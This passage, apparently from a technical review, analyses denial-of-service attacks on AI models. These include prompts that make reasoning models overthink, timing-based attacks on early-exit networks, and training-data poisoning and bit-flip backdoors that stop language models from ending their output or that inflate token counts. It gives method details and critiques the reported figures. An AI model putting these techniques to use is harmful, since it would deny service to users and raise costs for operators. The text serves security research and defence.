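Training by trial and error gets slower as it succeeds, because each success makes the next trial take longer. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter model took between 23 and 191 seconds on each of seven increasingly strong prompts. Liu and colleagues instead read the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt, and use a small network to predict from this how long the reasoning will be. The prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Its correlation with the true length was 0.75 on the prompts used for training and 0.56 on both new prompts and a different model, which is good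 enough to rank candidates.

The 8-billion-parameter attacker model first learns to keep its puzzles within a token budget of 128, 256 or 512. It then writes groups of eight puzzles and receives a reward for predicted length and for variety within the group. Without the reward for variety, it ended up writing nearly the same puzzle every time. Training the attacker requires full access to one open model, but attacking the others requires only queries.

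Liu and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives the average combined length of the reasoning and answer, in tokens, for the version with a 256-token budget. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, SimpleBench contains everyday reasoning puzzles, and AIME contains problems from a US mathematics competition.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleBench | AIME 2024 | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
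| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 4,267 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The headline figure for ReasoningBomb is an "amplification ratio" (output tokens divided by prompt tokens) of 286.7. With the 128-token budget, prompts averaging 60 tokens produced about 17,100 tokens. With the 512-token budget, prompts of 375 tokens produced about 17,600, so the ratio fell to 46.8 even though the operator's work increased slightly. Unmodified AIME problems have a ratio of 97.

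That ratio matters to an attacker with little bandwidth or a limit on prompt length, but it does not measure how much more work the operator does than for an ordinary request. The attack requires 16 times as much work as factual questions, 4.4 times as much as SimpleBench and 1.6 times as much as competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues report 6 to 7 times as much, using the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench as the baseline.

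AIME problems serve as naturally hard inputs, much like naturally hard pictures for early-exit networks. Anyone can copy these competition problems from the internet, and on average they produced outputs nearly two thirds as long as the attack did. Puzzles from an untrained copy of the attacker model produced about the same length, at 12,201 tokens. On the two tested models that do not reason before answering, the trained attack did either slightly better than AIME or worse. On the commercial reasoning models, it produced outputs 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as AIME did.

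On one open model, Nemotron 3, the puzzles raised the length of the average answer to about 32,500 tokens, close to what appears to be an output cap of 32,768. On the other models, most answers ended before the cap. Liu and colleagues measured the length of answers but not their correctness, which hardly matters to an attacker who has no use for the answer.

### Chatter Attack: prolonged self-doubt

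Miao and colleagues place a 20-token prefix before an ordinary question. They optimise the prefix so that the model begins its reasoning with a short phrase that expresses doubt, rather than targeting a long output or the end-of-sequence token. They chose a phrase the model was already likely to generate, because such text is easier to induce.

The loss has three parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{doubt}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

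The first part is the negative log-probability of the doubtful phrase. The second rewards the model for attending to that phrase whenever it later writes words such as "wait" or "however", which often open a new line of reasoning. The third rewards uncertainty about each next token, because a model normally grows more certain as it approaches its answer. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-7b) generated 8,088 tokens with the first part alone and 13,346 with all three.

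In the main experiments, the attacker had full access and the cap was 16,384 tokens. The table shows average output length, then accuracy, before and after the attack. MATH-500 contains harder, competition-style problems.

| Model | GSM8K, tokens | GSM8K, accuracy | MATH-500, tokens | MATH-500, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | 424 / 13,346 | 99% / 70% | 1,271 / 9,578 | 93% / 16% |
| QwQ-32b | 991 / 3,298 | 99.5% / 76% | 3,007 / 5,303 | 94% / 61% |
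| gpt-oss-20b | 253 / 1,980 | 98% / 71% | 390 / 1,893 | 81% / 52% |

The largest increase in output length was 31.5-fold, for R1-7b on GSM8K. The time taken rose 22-fold, from 4.7 to 105 seconds. On the same problems, output from the other two models grew much less, by factors of 3.3 and 7.8. On MATH-500, the factor for QwQ-32b was only 1.8.

Answers that hit the token cap before reaching a result cannot explain all of the lost accuracy, though Miao and colleagues consider them the main cause. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b averaged 1,980 tokens under attack, so at most 12 percent of its answers can have reached the cap, yet its accuracy fell by 27 points. In the sample output for R1-7b, the model mistakes the nonsense in the prefix for the task and tries to work out an encryption method instead of solving the arithmetic problem. Users can notice an attack that replaces the question more easily than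 one that prolongs the reasoning about it.

More randomness weakens the attack, as expected from the argument about sampling. R1-7b generated about 15,000 tokens on average at a temperature of 0.2, where it nearly always picks its most likely tokens, and 8,356 at a temperature of 1.0.

A version of the attack for attackers with limited access to the model replaces gradients with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how well different prefixes work and uses it to choose the next one to try. It lengthened R1-7b's output on GSM8K by a factor of 18.5, to 7,847 tokens. The score still includes the probability of the doubtful phrase, so the attacker needs a service that reveals some token probabilities, or a substitute for them.

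The same version also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its output on GSM8K grew from 240 to 2,860 tokens, a factor of 12. On three more demanding tests, output grew by factors of 2.6 for computer tasks in a terminal, 3.2 for expert-level academic questions and 3.0 for realistic professional work. As with OverThink, the factor is largest where the ordinary answer is shortest. The terminal tasks gained the most tokens, about 9,300 each.

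Prefixes crafted on small open models and sent unchanged to commercial services had less effect. They lengthened the outputs of a larger DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.4 on another set of mathematics problems, and those of OpenAI's o3 by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7. Measured accuracy hardly changed, but Miao and colleagues report that o3 without an attack scored only 58 percent on GSM8K and 8 percent on the other set. These scores are implausibly low for o3, so the grading probably missed many correct answers, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether the attack preserved accuracy.

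### The same attacks in other teams' tests

Three of these teams re-ran one another's attacks, and each found its own the strongest overall. Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 with FreshQA questions and found that it increased reasoning by only 12 percent, while OverThink increased it 14.6-fold. Liu and colleagues ran a version of OverThink on their ten models, and its average output was less than half as long as ReasoningBomb's. Miao and colleagues ran four versions of OverThink on R1-7b with GSM8K and measured lengthening factors of 1.2 to 2.0. On QwQ-32b, the generic version shortened the answers.

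The settings explain much of this. OverThink relies on a document that the model has reason to read, and a GSM8K question does not include one. ReasoningBomb writes standalone puzzles, so they are much less effective when combined with another question. Comparisons across all models also hide exceptions. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, OverThink produced longer outputs than ReasoningBomb on GPT-5 (11,301 tokens against 9,746 for ReasoningBomb's best version) and slightly longer ones on MiniMax-M2.

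Engorgio did worst outside the setting it was designed for. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its 256-token prompts produced 282 tokens on average, about a quarter of the length of an answer to a SimpleQA question, because the attack needs gradients from the target model and these tests allowed only queries. Even with full access to R1-7b, Miao and colleagues used it to lengthen answers on GSM8K only 1.3-fold. They optimised the prompts for an output length of 2,048 tokens but allowed up to 16,384, and they added the prompts to real questions, so the model could stop once it had answered.

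## Attackers with less access, and attackers who alter the model

Attacks such as DeepSloth, WAFFLE and GradAuto need the victim's weights, or at least the probabilities at every exit. Someone who can only send requests to a service has neither. Several teams have tested how much of the slowdown remains when the attacker works on a substitute network, or sees only answers and response times. Others have studied more powerful attackers who alter the model itself, and many of their attacks need no crafted input.

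### Inputs crafted on a substitute network

Hong and colleagues ran four transfer tests on CIFAR-10, each time crafting images to flatten the predictions at a substitute's early exits and feeding them to a different victim. When the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture, images crafted on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63 and its accuracy from 88 to 78 percent. Images crafted on VGG-16 barely changed MSDNet's efficacy, which went from 0.89 to 0.87, though its accuracy fell from 85 to 73 percent. Hong and colleagues take this as a hint that a good substitute has to use its own exits well. MSDNet may also be harder to slow, since it resisted their universal perturbation on CIFAR-10 too.

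In another test, the attacker knew the architecture but had only 10, 25 or 50 percent of the training data. The paper lists four efficacies for these three settings (0.66, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43), and the fourth is presumably for a substitute trained on all the data. If so, an attacker who has the architecture and all the training data, but not the victim's weights, raises VGG-16's compute about 2.3-fold (assuming evenly spaced exits), compared with 3.8-fold for an attacker with full access.

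An attack built on a substitute trained on CIFAR-100 lowered the CIFAR-10 victim's efficacy to 0.63. This was slightly stronger than the attack using a substitute trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and clearly weaker than the one using a quarter. The two datasets contain photographs of the same size and kind, so this is a mild case of an attacker not knowing the victim's task.

The last model attacked was SkipNet, which skips blocks and has no exits. Images crafted on MSDNet cut SkipNet's average saving from about 50 to 32 percent, or about 1.36 times the operations, and its accuracy from 94 to 37 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that skipping blocks and exiting early share a weakness. They don't report how random noise or an ordinary attack on accuracy would affect SkipNet's gates, so the slowdown may have little to do with the exits the images were designed to defeat.

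For language models, Coalson and colleagues trained substitute models on the victim's training data and used them to craft WAFFLE texts, again by flattening the exits' output distributions. The table shows the victim's efficacy before and after the attack.

| What differs between substitute and victim | RTE | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed (BERT, PastFuture) | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.33 |
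| Exit criterion (PABEE to PastFuture, both BERT) | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Underlying model (BERT to ALBERT, both PABEE) | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.34 |

An attacker who guesses the wrong exit criterion still causes a substantial slowdown, but one who guesses the wrong model causes almost none. Texts made for the wrong model still cut ALBERT's accuracy from 77 to 55 percent on RTE and from 91 to 74 percent on QQP. Errors therefore seem to transfer between models much better than slowdowns do, probably in part because replacing words can change the right answer.

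Haque and Yang studied a less informed attacker, who assumes that the victim is a fixed network and tries only to cause errors. The attacker sends the victim validation images along with noisy and brightened copies, about 55,000 queries in their example, and trains a fixed network of another architecture on the answers. On CIFAR-10, more than 40 percent of the PGD images crafted on that network left the early-exit versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-56 more than one exit later than the original images did. The same attack caused less delay when Haque and Yang crafted the images on the victim's own fixed version.

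The attack worked better when the attacker knew less about the network. More than 45 percent of the transferred images failed to change VGG-16's answer at the first exit. A perturbation that only partly works probably leaves an exit unsure, so the input continues to later layers, while one that fully works makes the exit confidently wrong and computation stops there.

### SlowBERT: finding the exit layer from the response time

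Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, let the attacker query the victim itself. Their search needs the layer $P$ at which a text exits and the class probabilities $F_P(x)$ that the model returns from that layer. It combines them in one score,

$$H = 100\,P - \mathcal{L}\big(F_P(x),\,\bar y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy to the even distribution $\bar y$. The exit layer dominates, and confidence only breaks ties. A two-class text that leaves at layer 3 with 95 percent confidence scores 298.5. An edit that leaves it at layer 3 but lowers the confidence to 85 percent scores 299.0, and one that gets it to layer 4 scores close to 400.

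Like WAFFLE, the attack ranks the words by deleting each in turn, then works down the ranking. For each word, it tries misspellings and near neighbours, and keeps the highest-scoring replacement if it beats the best score so far. The search stops once the text reaches the last layer.

An outside attacker can't see the layer at which the model exits, so SlowBERT infers it from the response time, which grows roughly in proportion to depth. The attacker sends many ordinary texts, records the response times and sorts them into groups, trying every number of groups from 2 to 24. The attacker takes the number that separates the times most cleanly as the number of exits, and uses each group's average as the expected time for that exit. This method found the correct number of exits, 12, on both tasks. The inferred layer was almost always right for early exits and more than 85 percent of the time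 for late ones.

The table shows the average exit layer, out of 12, on film reviews (SST-2) and paraphrase pairs (MRPC). Each cell gives the layer with no attack, then with full access, then with timing only.

| Model and task | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | Patience of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 1.9 / 9.0 / 8.8 | 6.4 / 10.9 / 10.5 |
| ALBERT, MRPC | 5.4 / 11.3 / 11.1 | 7.1 / 11.2 / 11.0 |
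| BERT, SST-2 | 2.8 / 10.1 / 9.9 | 6.8 / 11.4 / 10.9 |
| BERT, MRPC | 7.8 / 11.8 / 11.6 | 7.0 / 11.4 / 11.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a 4.57-fold increase in inference compute, but the average exits for ALBERT on film reviews imply an increase of about 4.7-fold when the attacker has full access to the model and 4.6-fold when the attacker sees only timing. Accuracy in that setting fell from 90 to 64 percent.

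Zhang and colleagues also tried DeepSloth's objective in the same search and found it nearly useless against patience, moving the average exit only from 7.1 to 7.3 on ALBERT and MRPC. WAFFLE also flattens the exits, but on the same task it removed most of the saving from an ALBERT model with a patience of 6. The search may have stalled because DeepSloth measures flatness differently from WAFFLE, using cross-entropy, which gives most weight to the most confident exits.

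Two conditions made the timing attack easier than it would be against a real service. The attack ran on a single server, apparently with no network delay or competing traffic to add noise to the timings. It also relied on the service returning probabilities. With labels alone, the attacker would lose the part of the score that shows whether an edit moves the input closer to the next exit.

### The exit taken is visible in the response time

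*Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) confirms that timing clearly reveals the exit to an observer close to the machine. In the study, a cloud provider can time each query but cannot see the customer's images or answers. On image networks with six exits, the provider inferred the exit with more than 99 percent accuracy, both on an RTX 4090 graphics card and inside a processor's protected enclave. Times for neighbouring exits differed by at least 0.26 milliseconds on the card and 1.04 milliseconds in the enclave, far more than repeated measurements varied.

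An outside customer would have to detect a timing difference of a quarter of a millisecond despite ordinary network delays, which is much harder, though averaging repeated queries removes some of the noise. Hiding exit times would therefore remove SlowBERT's main signal as well as protect privacy.

### Learning to estimate energy

EREBA is the query-only attack on networks that skip parts of themselves. According to Gu and colleagues, it trains a separate model to estimate how much energy an input will consume, then searches for inputs with high estimates, all without access to the target network's internals. They report that it increases energy use by up to 2,000 percent, to 21 times the original.

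That figure cannot describe a typical input. An input can use 21 times its normal energy only if it normally uses less than 5 percent of the network's maximum, and networks like SkipNet save at most half of that maximum on average. The figure probably comes from one input that normally uses very little energy, or from a baseline measured in some other way. Gu and colleagues also list SPLAT, a stealthy black-box attack on multi-exit models, but give no results for it.

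### How much survives, and the cost in queries

The next table compares the slowdown that weaker attackers caused with the slowdown from full access, in efficacy lost or layers added.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Queries to the victim | Share of full-access slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSloth | substitute with another architecture | none | 2% or 18%, by direction |
| DeepSloth | substitute trained on partial or other data | none | 14–45% |
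| WAFFLE | substitute based on the same language model | none | 54–75% |
| WAFFLE | substitute based on another language model | none | 7–10% |
| SlowBERT | answers and response times | 28–97 per text (ALBERT), plus timing samples | 85–99% |

The SlowBERT range leaves out one of 24 settings, in which the paper's two measures of slowdown contradict each other.

Querying the victim thus works far better than guessing at it, at least for short texts on a quiet server. But the queries can make the victim do more work than the finished text adds. For ALBERT on film reviews, SlowBERT needed about 72 queries per text, and the finished text added about 6.9 layers. Even if each query had used only the ordinary 1.9 layers, the search would have made the victim do as much extra work as 20 uses of the finished text. Someone who only wants to load the server could send 72 ordinary requests instead. Crafting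 a text makes sense if the attacker can plant it where the victim will process it repeatedly, or wants to delay one particular text.

Attacks on systems split between a device and the cloud may need less access, because the attacker only has to get an input past the device's exit. GateDrain does this using only routing decisions.

### Poisoned training

An attacker who can influence training doesn't have to craft special inputs later. In sponge poisoning, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker controls some of the updates to a model during training and uses them to make fewer of the network's intermediate values zero, which removes the saving on chips that skip zeros. In a simulation of such a chip, an attacker who controlled 5 to 15 percent of the updates raised energy use on every input, by a factor of up to 1.57, while accuracy stayed within 3 points. The effect should be small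 on ordinary graphics processors, which mostly don't skip zeros.

A variant called an energy backdoor raises energy use only for inputs that carry a trigger. This makes it harder to discover in acceptance tests, but the attacker again has to deliver inputs.

Poisoning a multi-exit network stops inputs from leaving early and raises the energy each layer uses, so the two effects multiply. If the network normally uses half its full compute and poisoning adds 20 percent to the energy per layer, each input takes 2.4 times the usual energy. Gu and colleagues give no measured factor for this attack. A buyer who checks exit rates on ordinary images would notice that hardly any leave early, but might not suspect an attack if the supplier presents that as normal for the model.

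A supplier can evidently change which inputs leave at which exit with little visible effect on the network. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, the supplier retrained networks so that images with a chosen property, such as the sex and ethnicity of the person shown, left at one particular exit. Accuracy fell by less than 1.3 points, and in eight of ten settings the speed-up fell by less than 0.1. The aim was to spy on inputs, and keeping the network fast helped hide the change. A supplier who wanted to slow the model could not hide the change that way.

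### Language models that never stop

Poisoning does the most damage when the output length is not fixed. The attacker adds examples to a language model's fine-tuning data that teach it never to produce the end-of-sequence token when the input contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues report that this succeeded every time with less than 1 percent of the data poisoned, and that the behaviour persisted after later safety training.

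Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran a version of this attack in *FragToken* on 50 ordinary requests with the trigger added. Average output grew 6.29-fold, from 325.5 tokens to about 2,047. The output cap was 2,048, so nearly every answer reached it. When only a tenth of the requests carried the trigger, total tokens rose by half.

BitHydra flips individual bits of a model's stored weights to make the end-of-sequence token improbable, so the attack needs no trigger. Gu and colleagues report that one to four flipped bits were enough to make any request run to the cap on ten language models of 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. So few flips can be enough because, in the common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit changes a value by a factor of 65,536.

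The attacker has to reach the server's memory, for instance through Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. One such attack slowed an object detector 20.4-fold with 31 bit flips.

### FragToken: the same text in more tokens

FragToken slows a language model without making its answers any longer to read. A tokeniser splits text in one standard way, but many other token sequences decode to the same text. For example, a model can generate a word that is normally one token as two halves, or letter by letter. Models rarely do this because their training text was split in the standard way, but fine-tuning can make them do it. Each extra token requires another pass through the model.

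Splitting everything as finely as possible damages the model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on such answers, it used 4.11 times as many tokens, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84 to 58 percent. They made three changes. The training answers come from the model itself, so only the spelling is new to it. The split pieces are merged back along the tokeniser's own merge rules, which keeps familiar fragments intact. And each answer gets its own target. If full splitting would multiply an answer's tokens by $R$, the target is

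$$\rho = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}(R-1),$$

kept between 2 and 5. The average $R$ was 4.55, so a typical 100-token answer becomes about 278 tokens in the training data.

On four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the finished attack used 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as the standard splitting of the same text, averaged over three tests. Average accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on three of the models and rose on the fourth. These averages make the attack look better than it was on mathematics, where all four models lost 3 to 6 points and the token count also grew least.

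On the 50 ordinary requests, the Llama model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, though the visible text was 10 percent shorter. The timings may be somewhat unreliable, since another poisoned model in the same comparison took three times as long without producing extra tokens. Because FragToken affects every request, its effect doesn't shrink when most users are honest. Attackers can also combine it with length attacks. Asking for a verbose answer produced 887 tokens from the original model and 2,020 from the altered one.

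Five detectors that look for strange inputs or repetitive output flagged 18 percent of FragToken's requests and 22 percent of the unmodified model's. None of them checks whether the model generated more tokens than the text needs. An operator can check this by running the tokeniser over the finished answer and comparing the count with the token log. The ratio of generated to needed tokens was 1.00 for the unmodified models and about 2 or more under attack.

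### Who could alter a model

| Change | Who could plausibly make it | Inputs affected | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge poisoning | a training contractor, or a participant in training shared among many parties | all | up to 1.57 in energy (simulated chip) |
| SkipSponge (edited weights) | someone who can edit the model file before deployment | all | 1.01 to 1.13 in energy |
| Multi-exit poisoning | whoever trains the exits | all | none given |
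| No-end-token poisoning | a supplier of fine-tuning data who can also send the trigger | those with the trigger | up to the output cap |
| BitHydra | someone who can disturb the server's memory | all | up to the output cap |
| FragToken | a fine-tuning contractor | all | 1.99 to 2.46 in tokens |

No-end-token poisoning requires the least from the attacker, because operators often collect fine-tuning data from outside sources and poisoning a small fraction of it is enough. SkipSponge needs less than 1 percent of the training data and no control over training, but it has very little effect. Flipping bits in a well-run data centre is the least likely of the six attacks.

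Contractor attacks are limited more by motive than by access. The contractor in FragToken hands over the model and gains nothing from the customer's higher bill, though one who also rented out the processors or charged by the token would profit. An attacker who can rewrite a model could also make it give wrong answers or leak data, which would usually do more harm. A slowdown, however, can pass for ordinary inefficiency, and Gu and colleagues point out that defences which inspect inputs find nothing unusual when the fault is in the weights. Removing the fault may require costly retraining.

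## Measurements on whole systems and reports from the field

A slowdown attack denies service only if the delay keeps someone from getting an answer in time, and researchers cannot observe that by measuring the model alone. The survey by Gu and colleagues points to three effects that the dilution and deadline formulas leave out. A limit on a queue or on output length can turn a delay into lost data. A system that carries information from one input to the next can stay slow after the attack stops. The harm also depends on what the system does when an answer is late. For example, a car that stops when its camera falls behind strands its passengers, while one that drives on may crash. Few of the attack studies in the survey report the figures needed to tell whether a slower model would make the whole system fail.

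### A network split between a device and the cloud

Hong and colleagues tested DeepSloth on a network split between two machines. A small device runs an MSDNet up to its first exit and answers if its prediction there is confident enough. Otherwise it sends the input to a cloud server that runs the rest. Hong and colleagues estimated that the round trip to a nearby Amazon server takes about 11 milliseconds, which they called optimistic.

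| Images | Sent to the cloud, ordinary | Sent to the cloud, attacked | Average delay, ordinary | Average delay, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

The average delays equal the share of images sent multiplied by 11 milliseconds, so they seem to leave out the computing time on both machines. The slowdown is then the share sent under attack divided by the share sent without it, about 19-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. The attack kept almost all images from leaving at the first exit on both datasets, but the slowdown was smaller on Tiny ImageNet because the device could seldom classify those images by itself even without an attack.

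The 1.5 to 5-fold amplification often quoted for DeepSloth comes from this experiment. It is the added delay divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker needs per image. In the table, the delay rises from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds for Tiny ImageNet, which gives 3.6 / 2 = 1.8, and from 0.5 to 11 milliseconds for CIFAR-10, which gives 10.5 / 2 = 5.3. These ratios are close to the published range. They compare different resources, because the attacker uses the 2 milliseconds to compute on a V100 processor, while the victim mostly waits for the network. An attacker who has taken over a camera would need a similar processor nearby, or would have to send each image elsewhere for crafting, which would add delay.

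The extra load on the cloud server may matter more than the extra delay per image. A server sized for 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images would receive 96 percent of them. Hong and colleagues kept the round trip fixed at 11 milliseconds, so their figures do not include any queueing delay at the server.

### GateDrain: other people's requests in the same queue

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied that queue in *GateDrain*. (Zonghua Gu also led the survey of the field, so its favourable account of this attack is not independent.) In their system, a small Jetson computer classifies an image in 1.3 milliseconds. If the probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by less than 0.72, it sends the image to a larger classifier on an A100 processor, which takes 27.4 milliseconds.

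The attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, in the direction that narrows the gap between the two leading classes. This raised the share of CIFAR-100 images that the device sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 percent. Changes of half a step were enough to send nearly all images to the cloud, while random changes of 16 steps raised the share to only 90.9 percent.

Attackers with less access also raised the share of images sent to the cloud. Images crafted on a substitute network raised it to 69.4 percent, and a single perturbation reused on all images raised it to 78.8 percent. An attacker who could observe only whether the device sent the image, and who tried up to 30 random perturbations per image, raised it to 88.5 percent. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues argue that an outsider could infer this from the response time, since a cloud answer takes about 20 times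 as long to compute as a local one, but they did not test this over a real network.

To find out what other users would experience, they simulated the cloud queue using processing times measured on the A100. Fifty clients send one image per second each, and the cloud server can process about 36.5 images per second. Ordinarily the devices pass on 23 images per second, so the server is busy 63 percent of the time. If half the clients are hostile and all their images go to the cloud, the load becomes

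$$50 \times (0.5 \times 0.46 + 0.5 \times 1) = 36.5$$

images per second, which is exactly the server's capacity. The slowest 1 percent of ordinary users' cloud requests then took at least 1,737 milliseconds, compared with 166 without the attack, a factor of 10.5. More than 95 percent of their cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds. The clients sent the same number of images as before, so an operator who counted requests would have noticed nothing.

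Increasing the share of hostile requests further did not lengthen the delay much, because the simulated queue holds at most 64 requests and refuses the rest. At 27.4 milliseconds each, 64 requests take 1,754 milliseconds, which is almost exactly where the delay levelled off. Beyond that point, the attack does further damage by causing more requests to be refused.

The factor of 10.5 depends on the scenario. With other arrival patterns, it ranged from 2.3 to 12.8 because the delay without an attack varied, while the delay under attack was always between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds. When all clients sent their images at the same moment, the slowest 1 percent took 757 milliseconds even without an attack. The scenario also assumes that the server is already fairly busy and processes one image at a time, and that half its clients are hostile. With 40 percent hostile clients, the delay for the slowest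 1 percent was about 0.8 seconds. The less informed attacker who reached 88.5 percent would, with half the clients, keep the server about 92 percent busy, which is roughly the load with 40 percent hostile clients.

The attack reduced accuracy on the device from 73 to 29 percent. The cloud model, which gives nearly all the answers under attack, classified 90.6 percent of the original images correctly and 82.4 percent of the attacked ones.

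An attacker who can send any image does not need perturbations. The device forwards about 46 percent of ordinary images to the cloud anyway, so an attacker who picks eight at random has a $1-(1-0.46)^8$, or 99 percent, chance of finding at least one to submit that would be forwarded. As with DeepSloth, perturbation is useful only when the attacker must slow the processing of a particular image.

### Choosing between a small and a large language model

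Some language model services similarly save money by answering easy prompts with a small model and sending difficult ones to a large model. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues point out the resemblance, but they tested only image classifiers and do not claim that every system of this kind is vulnerable.

The possible damage from attacking a router depends on the difference in cost between its two models. Suppose a large model costs 20 times as much per answer as a small one, and the router sends it 30 percent of prompts. The average answer costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units. An attacker who gets all their prompts sent to the large model raises their average to 20 units, about three times as much. Asking difficult questions may have the same effect, and the operator cannot easily refuse them because the large model is there to answer them. If the service instead runs the small model first and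 calls the large one only when the small one's confidence is low, an attacked request runs both models, as in GateDrain.

The survey by Gu and colleagues lists a two- to fourfold slowdown for *Misrouter*, which attacks a different kind of router, the one inside a mixture-of-experts model.

### Long answers on a shared server

A language model server works on many requests at once, and each step produces one token for every running request. Older servers ran a batch until its longest answer was complete, so one very long answer held up all the others. Most current servers use continuous batching, which starts a waiting request as soon as any answer finishes, while the longer answers continue.

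Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested whether attacks that lengthen outputs still hurt other users under continuous batching. They ran Qwen3 8B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on one L40S data-centre graphics card with 16 requests per batch. Between half and three quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, the attack that traps a model in repetition. Ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token, and each later token took about 5 milliseconds (7 percent) longer.

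Wang and colleagues explain that a long answer occupies only one of 16 places, while the other 15 keep opening up for new requests. If places open up often enough and there is enough memory, a hostile request delays the average new request by at most the time the server needs to read the hostile prompt, divided by the number of places. For a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, that is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes. They conclude that such attacks mostly slow down the attacker's own requests.

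The two conditions limit this result. An attacker with enough simultaneous requests can occupy all the places, and long answers use up memory even if places remain free.

### Filling the server's memory

To generate each token, a model needs intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of the same request. Recomputing them each time would be slow, so the server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache in the graphics card's memory. Every running request adds to the cache with each token, and the server frees that memory only when the request ends.

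Wang and colleagues give the formula for the amount stored per token: two (one key and one value) times the number of layers, the number of attention heads that store them, the length of each head's vector and the number of bytes per value. For a model with 36 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of length 128 in a two-byte format, this is

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \approx 147{,}000 \text{ bytes}.$$

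If 27 gigabytes are left after loading the model, the cache holds about 183,000 tokens. Twenty-three requests of 8,000 tokens each would fill it.

Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, has two phases. In the first, the attacker asks for answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens until the memory is nearly full. The default version of vLLM that they tested admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too, even short ones that would fit.

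In the second phase, the attacker sends cheaper requests of about 500 tokens, just enough to push the server over its memory limit. The server then evicts the most recently admitted request and later has to reprocess its prompt and partial answer. This may force the server to recompute thousands of tokens when the attacker has paid for only a few hundred extra. If the memory is already too full, the attacker pauses, since the next request evicted might be the attacker's own.

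An outside customer cannot see how full the memory is but can infer it from the time between tokens, which grows as the cache fills because the processor reads more of it at each step. Wang and colleagues used a copy of the target system to train a small model to estimate memory use from these times. The model chose the correct one of ten memory-use ranges 87 percent of the time.

The table shows the average wait for the first token, in seconds, for ordinary users on one graphics card. ExtendAttack is an earlier attack that makes a model decode parts of the question before it can answer. The last two columns show results for Fill and Squeeze, first with plainly worded requests for long texts and then with ExtendAttack's prompts.

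| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The abstract puts the delay from Fill and Squeeze at 75 to 742 times the normal wait. This matches the plain version on Qwen3 and Gemma, but on DeepSeek-R1 the factor was 68. The introduction gives 20 to 280 times relative to earlier attacks, and the survey by Gu and colleagues quotes this range. The increases over the normal wait are so large partly because that wait is only about a tenth of a second. Still, the average wait of 11 to 98 seconds on Qwen3 and Gemma is a denial of service for anyone in a conversation. Waits also varied widely. On Qwen3, the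 slowest 1 percent of requests waited at least 400 seconds and account for more than a third of the average.

The same table weakens the claim that attacks on output length do little by themselves. ExtendAttack alone raised the wait on Gemma 81-fold, and on DeepSeek-R1 it did more damage than the plain version of Fill and Squeeze. LoopLLM, which had hardly any effect in the first test, made Qwen3 users wait 12 times as long in this one. The server threw out 1,104 requests during that attack and none when there was no attack, so the long answers had evidently filled the memory. Long answers seem harmless to other users only until memory runs out, and the first test did not exhaust it.

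The older attacks worked even better on SGLang, another serving program. LoopLLM made Gemma users wait 267 seconds on average, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. Even Engorgio, which had no effect on vLLM, reached 201. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang setting aside room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it treats the server as full long before it is.

Fill and Squeeze is usually cheaper, costing less than a dollar per run on vLLM at the prices Wang and colleagues assume. Much of its advantage comes from combining the two phases. In one set of runs on Qwen3, the filling phase alone made users wait 3.6 seconds, the squeezing phase alone had no effect, and both together made users wait 12.1 seconds.

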